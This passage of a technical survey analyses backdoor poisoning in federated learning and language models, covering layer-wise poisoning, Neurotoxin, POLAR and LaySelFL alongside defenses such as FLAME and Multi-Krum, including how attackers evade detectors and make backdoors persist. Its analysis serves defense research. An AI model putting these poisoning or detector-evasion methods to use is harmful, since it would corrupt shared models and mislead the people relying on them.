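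The retraining test would be a good check on any claim that a layer is backdoor-critical. An evaluator could reset the layer, retrain it on clean images and see whether the backdoor returns. If it does, other layers also carried the backdoor.

### Transformers and adapters

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, the MLP. Papers often call a whole block a layer, although it contains several layers in the sense used here.

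Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, shows that small swaps can be misleading in such models. Khilar fine-tuned small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared. When Khilar disabled parts of a 32-block model, no run of four consecutive blocks proved necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight blocks together did. Replacing any one of those eight alone would probably have weakened the backdoor only slightly.

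Studies that trace a trigger through a running model also find early blocks important. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models of three sizes in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. The researchers copied internal activations from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one and measured how much the output changed. They found that the models recognized the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of their depth. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Many attention heads in early blocks assembled the signal, each contributing at most about 3% of the effect, and the MLP in the last block accounted for about 63%. Early blocks were therefore important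 for recognizing the trigger, and the last block for producing the French. But activation tests show where a model computes the backdoor, which need not be where poisoned training changed the weights most.

*Plato's Form* (2026), however, cites earlier findings that backdoors in language models lie mostly in intermediate blocks. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) cites work that places them in middle-to-late MLPs. Its own tests on Gemma-2B used a backdoor that appears only when someone compresses the model, and found that the early, middle and late thirds of the model all contributed. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling the learned attention of a single head in a key block cut the backdoor's success rate by 38% to 60%, far more than any early head contributed in the French case.

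The evidence is mixed even for BERT. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) examined the five bottom layers and found a strong link to the backdoor only in the word embedding, the table that turns words into numbers. The lack of a strong link elsewhere in those layers fits Zhuang and colleagues' finding that the critical attention weights lie near the output, but Zhuang and colleagues do not name the embedding as critical.

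Federated training of large language models often uses adapters, small sets of extra weights that clients train while the main model stays frozen. Khilar cites a study that used a score to tell poisoned adapters from clean ones. The score was 0.07 and 0.27 in early layers and between 0.74 and 0.79 in layers 21 and 27. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared adapters with full fine-tuning and isolated a backdoor's signal under both methods at all four depths tested, from layer 14 to layer 26.

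Detecting a backdoor in a layer does not mean that the layer causes it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) found features in attention and MLP outputs that reliably fired on the trigger, but removing them rarely stopped the language switch. Removing features from the residual stream, the running total that all blocks add to, could stop it. Khilar likewise could read the trigger from certain early weights, but restoring all of them to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. Layer substitution at least tests causes, because it measures what happens to the backdoor after a layer is swapped.

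### What a check on the last layer would miss

The final layer, which turns features into class scores, was critical for every fixed pattern tested on ResNet-18. In the small Fashion-MNIST network, however, the critical layer is the second-to-last. A defender who watched only the final layer would miss that backdoor, as well as the image-filter backdoor on ResNet-18 and the text backdoors in BERT and DistilBERT.

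Even with the square trigger on ResNet-18, detecting the final layer is not enough to stop the backdoor. Zhuang and colleagues measured the distance between each critical layer of a malicious client and the same layer in other clients. The final layer deviated clearly, but the critical convolutional layers hardly did, and they carried the backdoor into the global model.

A longer fixed list has a similar weakness, because attackers can choose which layers to train. Khilar froze the early blocks, including all those the detector scanned, trained backdoors in the remaining layers, and then filled the frozen blocks with noise of a normal size. All eight backdoors still worked every time, and the detector found none of the triggers. Some defenses, such as *FedSurrogate* (2026), avoid a fixed list by scoring the layers afresh from the clients' updates.

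## Attacks that change only the backdoor-critical layers

Zhuang and colleagues presented the layer-wise poisoning attack at ICLR 2024. The malicious client uses layer substitution analysis to find the backdoor-critical layers and poisons only those. It fills the remaining layers with an average of clean models, so the model it submits can be closer to the middle of the honest models than most honest models are.

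### How the attacker builds its model

The attacker wants the backdoor to work as often as possible in the next global model, after the server has filtered and averaged the submissions. It chooses a selection vector v with one entry per layer. An entry of 1 puts the poisoned version of that layer into the submitted model, and an entry of 0 puts in a clean version. Testing every possible vector would take far too long, and the attacker cannot find the best one by following gradients, because a filter such as FLAME makes yes-or-no decisions. Zhuang and colleagues therefore use a simple search:

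1. The client runs layer substitution analysis and sets v to 1 for the critical layers and 0 for the rest.
2. The malicious clients train clean copies of the global model on their own data and average them.
3. The client assembles a model from this average and its own poisoned copy.
4. It runs the filter that it expects the server to use, with the clean copies standing in for honest clients. If the filter rejects the assembled model, the client changes one entry of v from 1 to 0 and tries again.

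In step 3, layer j of the submitted model is

average clean layer j, if v_j = 0

λ × poisoned layer j + max(0, 1 − λ) × average clean layer j, if v_j = 1

The setting λ controls the strength of the attack. At λ = 1 the critical layers are fully poisoned, and at λ = 0.5 they lie halfway between the poisoned version and the average clean version. In the ten-layer example used earlier, the fully reversed layer was at a squared distance of 2.6 from an honest client's copy of that layer. Setting λ to 0.5 reduces this distance to about 1.2, which is less than the 1.4 between two honest clients.

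When λ is greater than 1, the clean term disappears and the formula scales up the poisoned layer. Zhuang and colleagues compare this to model replacement, but the formula as written scales the layer's weights, while model replacement scales only the update.

Step 4, called adaptive layer control, removes layers "in the order in which they are added" during the analysis. Taken literally, this means removing the most important layer first. Removing layers in the opposite order would preserve more of the backdoor, so the wording may be imprecise.

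The attacker doesn't need to know whether the server uses a filter. If it sees no sign of one, it assumes a strict filter such as FLAME or Multi-Krum. This makes the attacker more cautious than necessary when the server is undefended.

Steps 2 and 4 both depend on having several malicious clients. An attacker with only one client has a single clean model, so there is nothing to average, and it can guess what honest models look like only from its own data.

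### Results against Multi-Krum and FLAME

Zhuang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, ten of them malicious. In each of 200 rounds, the server selected ten clients, exactly one of them malicious. Each client made two passes over its data. The trigger was the usual square. The strength λ was 1 for VGG19 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 0.5 for the small network on Fashion-MNIST.

The table shows the layer-wise attack's acceptance rates and average backdoor success, with the plain square's success for comparison. All figures are percentages, and the success rates are means of five repeated experiments.

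| Network | Data | Defense | Malicious acceptance | Benign acceptance | Backdoor success | Success of plain square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Non-IID | Multi-Krum | 91.0 | 34.3 | 75.9 | 7.8 |
| VGG19 | Non-IID | FLAME | 93.0 | 59.4 | 60.7 | 7.8 |
| VGG19 | IID | Multi-Krum | 99.5 | 33.3 | 94.4 | 2.5 |
| VGG19 | IID | FLAME | 100 | 55.7 | 82.9 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Non-IID | Multi-Krum | 93.0 | 34.1 | 90.1 | 4.0 |
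| ResNet-18 | Non-IID | FLAME | 93.0 | 59.4 | 90.2 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-18 | IID | Multi-Krum | 94.4 | 34.0 | 95.2 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-18 | IID | FLAME | 99.0 | 58.8 | 89.4 | 3.3 |
| Small network | Non-IID | Multi-Krum | 78.1 | 35.8 | 74.9 | 0.4 |
| Small network | Non-IID | FLAME | 100 | 55.7 | 74.9 | 0.1 |
| Small network | IID | Multi-Krum | 68.1 | 36.9 | 82.5 | 0.1 |
| Small network | IID | FLAME | 99.0 | 55.7 | 90.7 | 0.5 |

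Multi-Krum keeps four of ten updates, so random selection would accept the attacker's update in 40% of rounds. Multi-Krum did worse, accepting it in 68% to 99.5% of rounds, as one would expect if the averaged layers make the malicious update more central than the honest ones.

The layer-wise attack also made FLAME reject more honest updates. On ResNet-18 with non-IID data, FLAME accepted about 5.3 honest updates per round under this attack, compared with about 6.7 when the attacker used the plain square trigger. The cluster may form around the malicious update, leaving out honest clients with unusual data.

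That probably explains some of the lost accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues say that their attacks do not decrease main-task accuracy, but under FLAME, accuracy on the two larger networks was three to six points lower than with the plain square. A server operator would have trouble noticing the drop without a comparison run.

On the larger networks, both defenses accepted the layer-wise attack more often with IID data than with non-IID data, whereas the plain square trigger was more likely to be accepted with non-IID data. The attacker's own clean models probably approximate the honest clients' models better when all clients hold similar data.

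Zhuang and colleagues also tested the attacks on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,550 devices. The layer-wise attack succeeded 91% of the time against FLAME, compared with 1.5% for the attack with a plain square trigger. They describe FEMNIST as a real-world non-IID dataset, but they merged the devices into 100 clients of about 35 devices each, which evens out much of the variation between writers.

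The subnet replacement attack shows that changing few parameters is not enough to avoid detection. It overwrites a narrow path through the network, about 3% of the parameters, without limiting how far the resulting model lies from an honest one. On ResNet-18, it succeeded at least 97% of the time with no defense but less than 5% under Multi-Krum or FLAME.

### Results against other defenses

For the remaining defenses, Zhuang and colleagues report backdoor success and main-task accuracy but no acceptance rates. FLDetector looks for malicious clients by checking whether each client's updates are consistent over time. FLARE compares the internal representations clients' models produce for a few clean examples, and the robust learning rate compares the signs of clients' updates at each coordinate. The figures are average backdoor success rates, in percent, on non-IID data.

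| Defense | VGG19, square | VGG19, layer-wise | ResNet-18, square | ResNet-18, layer-wise | Small network, square | Small network, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 83.6 | 70.5 | 89.1 | 99.9 | 78.8 |
| FLTrust | 67.3 | 65.4 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 77.1 |
| FLDetector | 95.4 | 86.7 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 66.1 | 96.3 |
| FLARE | 94.5 | 70.2 | 6.2 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 78.2 |
| Robust learning rate | 74.0 | 89.2 | 60.8 | 82.1 | 15.1 | 0.0 |

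The advantage over the plain square trigger is much less consistent here. Against FLTrust, the layer-wise attack was slightly worse on both large networks, and its success rate had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across repetitions, so some runs must have gone badly. But FLTrust did not stop the plain square trigger either, so an attacker facing it had little reason to target single layers.

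FLDetector and FLARE blocked the plain square-trigger attack on ResNet-18 but not on VGG19, where the plain attack outperformed the layer-wise one. The FLDetector results come from a different setup, in which every client made one pass over its data in each of 500 rounds.

On the small network, the cautious setting λ = 0.5 weakened the layer-wise attack. With no defense, it succeeded 79% of the time, while the plain square-trigger attack succeeded almost every time. The robust learning rate defense stopped the layer-wise attack completely on this network, and Zhuang and colleagues responded with a separate attack that flips the signs of the critical layers.

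### Which parts of the attack matter

A high acceptance rate may only mean that the defense lets any small change through. When Zhuang and colleagues poisoned non-critical layers instead, FLAME accepted the updates 98.5% of the time on both VGG19 and ResNet-18, compared with 100% for critical layers. But the backdoor worked far less often, with its success rate falling from 83.9% to 3.4% on VGG19 and from 89.9% to 46.5% on ResNet-18.

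The choice of layers hardly affected whether FLAME accepted the update, but it largely determined whether the update planted a backdoor. On VGG19, the server accepted a malicious client in nearly every round, yet the global model ended up with almost no backdoor. Judging the defense by its malicious acceptance rate alone would have made it look like a complete failure.

The attacker doesn't have to get the set of layers exactly right. Zhuang and colleagues added randomly chosen non-critical layers to the set, up to 90% of the number of critical ones, and the backdoor still succeeded at a high rate.

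They also switched off averaging and adaptive layer control, separately and together, on ResNet-18 with non-IID data. They call the network VGG19 in the text, but the full attack's 93% acceptance rate matches their main results for ResNet-18.

| Averaging | Adaptive layer control | Malicious acceptance (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 51.8 | 87.6 |
| No | Yes | 66.5 | 93.4 |
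| Yes | No | 76.0 | 87.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 93.0 | 90.7 |

The attack works without averaging or adaptive control. Poisoning the critical layers of an otherwise clean model achieved 52% acceptance, whereas Multi-Krum and FLAME each accepted the plain square less than 6% of the time on the same network and data. Adding averaging and adaptive control raised acceptance by another 41 percentage points, but raised the backdoor's success by only three.

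Zhuang and colleagues write that the two mechanisms increase both acceptance and success. The evidence that they increase success is weak, since the best result came without averaging. An attacker whose updates are accepted in about half the rounds can apparently maintain the backdoor about as well as one whose updates are accepted in almost every round. Cutting malicious acceptance from 93% to 52% may therefore give a defender very little protection.

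### Where the attack fails

The attacker needs to take part fairly often. On ResNet-18 with non-IID data, the attack still worked when 2% of clients were malicious, which meant one attack every five rounds, but failed at 1%, or one every ten rounds. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that averaging with honest updates removes the backdoor between attacks. However, at 1% the attacker also had only one client out of 100 and could no longer benefit from averaging clean models, so the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

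This limit protects very large networks more than small consortia, where a single malicious member may take part in every round.

The attack still got past FLAME when client data was very skewed (q = 0.8, where about 80% of a client's images belong to one class). It failed against Multi-Krum at q = 0.7 and q = 0.8, but main-task accuracy was below 40% in those runs. The model had barely learned to classify images, so the attack's failure is weak evidence that Multi-Krum can stop it.

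Flip, a defense that reconstructs likely triggers and trains the model to ignore them, reduced the backdoor's success at λ = 1. Flip does not rely on the malicious update looking unusual, so hiding the poison in a few layers does not protect the attack. However, Zhuang and colleagues made the defense easier by assuming that the server knew the trigger's shape.

They then raised λ to 5. The backdoor's success rate fluctuated but averaged about 60%, because the attacker kept restoring the backdoor after Flip removed it. Adding Multi-Krum to Flip stopped an ordinary scaling attack but not the layer-wise attack at λ = 5. This is surprising, since a layer five times its normal size should be easy to detect. Adaptive control may have reduced the attack to a few small layers, but Zhuang and colleagues do not report which layers remained.

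A much narrower range of attack strengths escaped detection on the small network, where Multi-Krum detected the attack once λ exceeded 0.7 and FLAME once λ exceeded 0.6. This network's one critical layer makes up nearly the whole model. An attacker can change the critical layers more without being detected when they account for a small part of the total distance.

Zhuang and colleagues also concede that the attack may not support the very large scaling factors, around 100, that plant a backdoor in a single round, in which case the attacker has to participate in multiple rounds.

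### Retraining the inserted layers

The Layer Smoothing Attack of Foroughi and colleagues adds a retraining step so that the inserted layers work with the rest of the clean model. The client inserts the critical layers into its clean model, freezes everything else, and trains the inserted layers on poisoned data for a few more passes. It then uses the same averaging and λ formula as the original attack.

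The retrained layers still fit the rest of the model only approximately, because the client retrains them inside its own clean model but submits them inside the average of several clean models. The server then averages that submission with the models from honest clients, which changes the layers and their surroundings further.

Foroughi and colleagues also reran the original attack, so their paper is a useful check on the 2024 results. The table compares the two papers' results under FLAME with non-IID data. Each cell gives malicious acceptance followed by backdoor success, in percent.

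| Network | Layer-wise poisoning, Zhuang and colleagues | Layer-wise poisoning, Foroughi and colleagues | Layer Smoothing Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.0 / 90.2 | 57.0 / 82.1 | 89.5 / 97.0 |
| VGG19 | 93.0 / 60.7 | 65.5 / 92.5 | 97.0 / 93.0 |
| Small network | 100 / 74.9 | 46.5 / 65.6 | 97.0 / 66.3 |

The rerun confirms that the attack plants a working backdoor on all three networks despite FLAME. FLAME accepted 64% of honest updates on ResNet-18 and 62% on the small network, and a smaller share of the attacker's updates on both, so the rerun does not confirm that FLAME accepts the attacker's updates at a higher rate than honest ones.

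Under Multi-Krum, the original attack reached 84% on ResNet-18, 57% on VGG19 and 71% on the small network. These figures are lower than the 2024 paper's but far above those for the plain square. The two papers' acceptance rates differ too much for either to serve as a general estimate.

Under FLAME, retraining seems to help most on ResNet-18, where attack success rose by 15 points. On the other two networks, acceptance rose by 31 and 50 points, but success changed by less than one point. Under Multi-Krum, success on VGG19 rose from 57% to 88%, the largest gain in the paper against either filter.

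These gains deserve some caution. Foroughi and colleagues report the best run for each attack, not an average. Their figures for the plain square under FLAME and Multi-Krum appear to be copied from Zhuang and colleagues, whose published averages are identical. With Multi-Krum on ResNet-18, main-task accuracy was 73.5% without an attack and 78.5% with the Layer Smoothing Attack. There is no obvious reason for an attack to improve the model by five points, so differences of that size are probably noise.

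### Learning which layers to poison

POLAR, an attack by Yu and colleagues, also poisons only a few layers but chooses them by reinforcement learning instead of ranking them. Every layer starts with a 50% probability of selection. The malicious client draws several random sets of layers, inserts each set into a clean model and measures how well the backdoor works. It then raises the probabilities of layers in successful sets and lowers the others. A penalty on high probabilities keeps the sets small, and the next round starts from what the client has already learned.

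This approach scores sets of layers, so it can find pairs that work well together even if neither layer ranks highly alone. However, it requires many more backdoor tests, one for each set in each learning step.

With FLARE as the defense and non-IID data, POLAR succeeded 74% of the time on ResNet-18, 75% on VGG19 and 92% on the small network, compared with 60%, 65% and 76% for the original attack. Yu and colleagues write that the original attack often fails against recent defenses, which is harsh given that it succeeded at least 60% of the time here.

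The results for the original attack under FLARE and with no defense are all within about six points of those in the 2024 paper. This is decent evidence that the numbers are reproducible, but the evidence isn't fully independent because Yang Hua is an author of both papers.

### LaySelFL

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced the LaySelFL attack in *Eliminate Distance Differences Induced by Backdoor Attacks*. They observed that poisoned models stand out most in the early rounds of an attack, before the global model has learned the backdoor. LaySelFL selects the layers most sensitive to the backdoor, penalizes their distance from the global model during training, and clips the changes in the other layers.

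Papernotes' *Eliminate Distance Differences Induced by Backdoor Attacks*, a secondhand summary of the paper, describes the procedure in more detail. The client trains a clean copy and a poisoned copy of the global model. It scores each layer by how differently the layer changes during the two training runs and how far apart the copies end up, then selects the highest-scoring layers. It divides these into groups and poisons one group per round, which spreads the change over time. In the remaining layers, it limits each coordinate's change to 0.05 in either direction.

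This score measures how much a layer changes, whereas layer substitution tests whether the backdoor depends on that layer. A layer could change a lot without the backdoor depending on it. The score also sums absolute changes over all coordinates, so it favors large layers unless the attacker corrects for their size.

The selection is also fairly broad. According to Papernotes, the default for ResNet-18 is 60 layers. That network has 62 layers of trainable parameters, or 122 if the count includes the statistics stored for normalization, so LaySelFL selects either nearly all the layers or about half of them. The change in any one round stays small because LaySelFL rotates between groups.

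Six of the 19 clients in the experiments were malicious, or about 32%, compared with 10% in the 2024 paper. Li and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and EfficientNet on three image datasets. They compared LaySelFL with poisoning the whole model, using either a fixed BadNets trigger or A3FL, a method that optimizes the trigger. The summary lists no comparison with the layer-wise poisoning attack, so the results do not show that LaySelFL improves on it.

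With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum held the whole-model attacks to 3% success with the fixed trigger and 1% with A3FL. LaySelFL raised these rates to 53% and 99.8%. Against MultiMetric, which combines several distance measures, it raised A3FL's success from 1.4% to 76% but the fixed trigger's only from 4% to 18%, so much of the danger came from A3FL's optimized trigger. LaySelFL weakened the attack when the defense was already failing. Against FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients with suspiciously similar updates, success with the fixed trigger fell from 98% to 55%.

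Li and colleagues report a 25% increase in attack effectiveness and a drop in defense effectiveness to 4%. According to Papernotes, both percentages are shares of the 60 combinations tested. A defense counts as effective if it keeps backdoor success below 10%, so the 18% result against MultiMetric counts as a successful attack. By this measure, the defenses stopped 26.6% of the original attacks and 4% of those that used LaySelFL.

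The restrictions on the poisoned layers may also be too strict in some settings. In a test with four malicious clients, removing both the rotation between groups and the distance penalty raised the fixed trigger's success rate under Multi-Krum from 54% to 96%. According to the summary, this pair of restrictions was necessary against distance-based defenses elsewhere, especially on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. An attacker would need to adjust them for each case without seeing the server's filter.

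### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

All of these attacks rely on a malicious client that takes part repeatedly, and the layer-wise poisoning attack failed when the client could take part only once in ten rounds. *Persistent and Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Layerwise Model Poisoning* (NeurIPS 2025) chooses layers for persistence as well as stealth, aiming to let an attacker who takes part only briefly leave a backdoor that survives many later rounds of honest training. The paper reports high and lasting backdoor success on CIFAR-10, EMNIST handwritten characters and Reddit text, under what it calls advanced defenses.

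A poisoned layer can get past a filter and into the average but still lose its backdoor if honest clients keep changing the same parameters. Honest training changes some parameters in a layer more than others, so an attacker who wants the backdoor to last has reason to choose individual coordinates within the layer.

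## Attacks on coordinates that honest clients rarely update

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) made backdoors last longer by keeping them out of the coordinates that honest clients change most. There is good evidence that the attack lasts, but much less that it is hard to detect, although later papers often describe it as both.

### How Neurotoxin chooses coordinates

Zhang and colleagues use a toy model to explain why backdoors fade after the attacker leaves. The backdoor depends on a single weight, which the attacker raises before leaving. If the main task also uses that weight, honest clients may lower it again in any later round. The attacker's change should last longer in a weight that honest training barely alters.

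Most weights are of this kind in any given round. Most of the norm of an averaged honest update sits in a small share of the coordinates, a pattern that researchers had already used to compress updates. Neurotoxin uses it as follows:

1. The malicious client takes the last global update, which is the change that the server made to the global model in the previous round.
2. It ranks the coordinates by the size of that change and puts the top k% off limits. The last update serves as a forecast of where honest clients will make large changes next.
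3. It trains on poisoned data as usual, but after computing the gradient for each batch it sets the off-limits entries to zero.
4. It submits the result.

Step 3 adds one line of code to an ordinary backdoor attack, and the client needs no access to anyone else's update.

In an invented example with ten coordinates and k = 20, the attacker leaves out coordinates 1 and 4, which hold about 99% of the squared norm of the last global update.

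| Coordinate | Last global update | Plain poisoned update | Poisoned update without coordinates 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 7 | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 9 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The last column simply deletes two entries, whereas real training would adjust the other eight to make up for the loss.

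Suppose the server averages updates from ten clients, and honest clients keep making the same changes as in the last round. The plain attack adds 0.04 to coordinate 4 of the global model, but a single honest round subtracts 0.60, more than enough to undo it. Both attacks add 0.03 to coordinate 6, and honest clients need three rounds to undo that change.

The attacker still changes seven of the ten coordinates, so its update is not sparse. Zhang and colleagues got their best results with an even smaller k, between 1 and 5, which leaves at least 95% of the coordinates open to the attacker. Here k must be the percentage of coordinates left out, because their algorithm excludes the top k% and they treat k = 0 as the plain attack. Their wording can mislead, because they also write that the attack stays within the "bottom-k%" of coordinates, which taken literally would confine the backdoor to 1%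 of the model when k = 1.

### How long the backdoor lasts

Zhang and colleagues ran ten tasks on six datasets, covering next-word prediction on Reddit posts, sentiment analysis of tweets and movie reviews, and image classification. The networks included an LSTM (an older type of language model), GPT-2 with 120 million parameters, and ResNet-18. Each simulated federation had 1,000 to 8,000 devices, and ten took part in each round.

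In the Reddit tasks, the trigger is the start of a sentence, such as "People in Athens are", and the attacker wants the model to complete it with an insult. For the image backdoors, the attacker relabels images rather than stamping a square on them. Some are ordinary images of one class relabeled as another, and others are unusual images, such as Southwest Airlines planes relabeled as trucks.

The attacker controls one device in each round it attacks and leaves for good after a limited number of rounds. On Reddit, the plain attack needed at least 40 rounds to reach 100% success on every trigger. That is 40 poisoned updates out of as many as 22,000, or about 0.2%. The server clips every update to the smallest norm that doesn't harm honest training.

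The main measure is lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves until backdoor success falls below 50%. The table gives lifespans for the Reddit LSTM at k = 5, with the plain attack first and Neurotoxin second. The three trigger sets concern nationalities, skin colors and roads in particular places.

| Triggers | 40 rounds of attack | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
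| Nationalities | 11 / 67 | 18 / 110 | 44 / 197 | 55 / 235 |
| Skin colors | 17 / 70 | 25 / 105 | 78 / 123 | 108 / 173 |
| Roads | 18 / 54 | 63 / 147 | 124 / 235 | 159 / 173 |

In the best-known result, shown in the first cell, Neurotoxin kept the backdoor above 50% for 67 rounds instead of 11. Its advantage shrinks as the attacker gets more rounds, and is only 9% in the last cell.

The choice of k also matters a great deal. These are lifespans after 80 rounds of attack.

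| k (%) | Nationalities | Skin colors | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain attack) | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 1 | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 3 | 122 | 187 | 292 |
| 5 | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15 | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 25 | 49 | 4 | 24 |
| 35 | 40 | 1 | 11 |
| 45 | 6 | 1 | 16 |

At k = 15, two of the three backdoors already vanish sooner than under the plain attack. The backdoor apparently depends on some of the coordinates that the main task uses heavily, so the attacker can't train it well without them. A defense test with a badly chosen k would make Neurotoxin look weaker than it is.

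Results on the other tasks were mixed. With ordinary relabeled images, the backdoor's lifespan rose from 116 to 279 rounds on CIFAR-10 and from 943 to 1,723 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Results improved little on GPT-2 and the movie reviews because the plain backdoor was already easy to plant. Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract to double the durability of earlier backdoors, which seems fair for the harder tasks.

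On CIFAR-10, the error on backdoored inputs rises less sharply when the weights shift after a Neurotoxin attack than after the plain attack. The largest curvature was 210 for Neurotoxin and 899 for the plain attack. Honest training shifts the weights, and a given shift does less damage to the backdoor when the error surface is flatter.

Neurotoxin's choice of coordinates also makes it more sensitive to noise. When the server added a little random noise to the model, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell by about 40%, from 70 rounds to 41, while the plain attack's fell by about a quarter, from 17 to 13. The noise affects every coordinate equally, including those that honest clients rarely update, so Neurotoxin loses some of its protection. It still lasted about three times as long as the plain attack.

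### Durability is not stealth

Zhang and colleagues designed Neurotoxin for durability, which is how long a backdoor survives after the attacker stops. Stealth is how easily a poisoned update gets past the server's checks, and a backdoor can have either property without the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that real deployments don't use detectors, because secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server.

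Zhang and colleagues tested one detector on MNIST. It uses a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal updates and flags those it reconstructs badly. It failed to keep the backdoor out, which they attribute to the attacker's realistic training data, not to the choice of coordinates. They did not test Multi-Krum or FLAME.

Leaving out the busiest coordinates could make an update easier to detect. In the ten-coordinate example, the plain poisoned update has a cosine of 0.37 with the last global update. Leaving out coordinates 1 and 4 lowers the cosine to −0.02 and raises the squared distance from 1.31 to 1.44, because the poisoned update no longer includes the large change that honest clients make in coordinate 1. FLTrust would give this update no weight if its reference update resembled the last global update. The layer-wise poisoning attack avoids the problem by filling the layers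 it doesn't poison with an average of clean models, whereas Neurotoxin leaves the excluded coordinates unchanged. How much this matters in a real network depends on how closely individual honest updates agree on the busiest coordinates.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes a general tension between avoiding detection and making a backdoor durable. The more an update deviates from honest ones, the easier it is to detect, but the harder it is to remove its backdoor by editing the model afterward without hurting the main task. Neurotoxin tries to make its backdoor durable by choosing which coordinates to change instead of making a larger change. The noise experiment suggests that this works only partly when the server itself perturbs the coordinates that honest clients rarely update.

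### How existing defenses fared

*FedSurrogate* calls Neurotoxin "stealth-optimised" and provides the best available test of that description, because it runs Neurotoxin and a plain backdoor against the same seven earlier defenses. The experiments had 20 clients, four of them malicious, and every client took part in all 100 rounds. The trigger was a 3×3 red square. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last two columns are for Neurotoxin on non-IID data.

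| Defense | Success, plain backdoor, non-IID | Success, Neurotoxin, non-IID | Success, Neurotoxin, IID | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.6 | | |
| FLAME | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 100 | 31.9 |
| FoolsGold | 70.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 99.3 | 32.5 |
| Snowball | 5.0 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 100 | 87.6 |
| AlignIns | 87.8 | 93.2 | 0.3 | 30.5 | 41.9 |
| FedGrad | 0.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 1.0 | 98.0 |
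| FLShield | 99.7 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| SPMC | 99.5 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 |

FLAME, which checks whole updates, caught every malicious update but also rejected about five of the 16 honest clients in each round, leaving 11. Eleven is the smallest majority of 20 clients and FLAME's usual minimum cluster size, so FLAME probably kept only the most tightly grouped clients. It rejected almost the same share of honest clients under the plain backdoor, so Neurotoxin didn't cause these rejections. They reduced main-task accuracy to 83.5%, compared with 89.7% without a defense.

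AlignIns, which compares the direction and signs of updates, let Neurotoxin reach 93.2% on non-IID data but held it to 0.3% on IID data. It did almost as badly against the plain backdoor on non-IID data, so the data distribution explains its failure better than Neurotoxin's choice of coordinates does. *FedSurrogate* argues that Neurotoxin preserves an update's overall direction, but the 93.2% figure is weak evidence that this hides the attack from direction checks.

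FedGrad, which compares updates to the final layer, is the only defense in the table that stopped the plain backdoor but failed completely against Neurotoxin. It rejected 1% of the malicious updates and 98% of the honest ones, separating the two groups almost perfectly but keeping the malicious one. The malicious updates evidently looked different from the honest ones, so the attack did not succeed through stealth. On non-IID Fashion-MNIST, however, FedGrad held Neurotoxin to 0.3%.

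FoolsGold, by contrast, stopped Neurotoxin but not the plain backdoor. All four attackers exclude the same coordinates, which probably makes their updates more alike, and FoolsGold penalizes similar updates.

Snowball kept backdoor success below 10%, but it rejected so many honest clients that main-task accuracy fell to 34%. FLShield and SPMC failed against both attacks, so their failures can't be attributed to Neurotoxin in particular.

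A split like this can refute the claim that Neurotoxin evades whole-update checks in general, but it can't show which kind of check works best, because the defenses differ in many ways besides what they measure and several of them change places on IID data. It also can't show how long the backdoor lasts after the attackers leave, since they never left. A fifth of all clients were malicious in every round, so the attackers had far more influence than in the original experiments, where they supplied at most 1% of the updates. They also made five passes over their data while honest clients made two, which may have made them easier to detect.

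The attack's implementation could matter too. *FedSurrogate* describes Neurotoxin as changing only the bottom k% of coordinates. If the code does this with a small k, the experiments tested a much sparser attack than the original Neurotoxin.

### Few changed parameters, large distance

A truly sparse change is not necessarily stealthier. Multi-Krum and FLAME both stopped the subnet replacement attack in tests by Zhuang and colleagues, although it changes only about 3% of the parameters.

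Suppose honest training typically moves each coordinate by r. An attacker who changes only 3% of the coordinates can move each of them by r / √0.03, or about 5.8r, before its update is as long as an honest one. Subnet replacement gives the chosen weights new values, while one round of honest training normally changes a weight by only a small fraction of its value. Replacement can therefore easily move the chosen weights by more than 5.8r, which makes the update longer than an honest one.

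Zhuang and colleagues note that attacks of this kind leave distance out of the optimization. That was reasonable for their original use, tampering with a finished model, because no server compares the result with other clients' models. In federated learning, an attacker would also have to limit how far the chosen weights move, which might leave too little change for the backdoor to work.

### PerDoor

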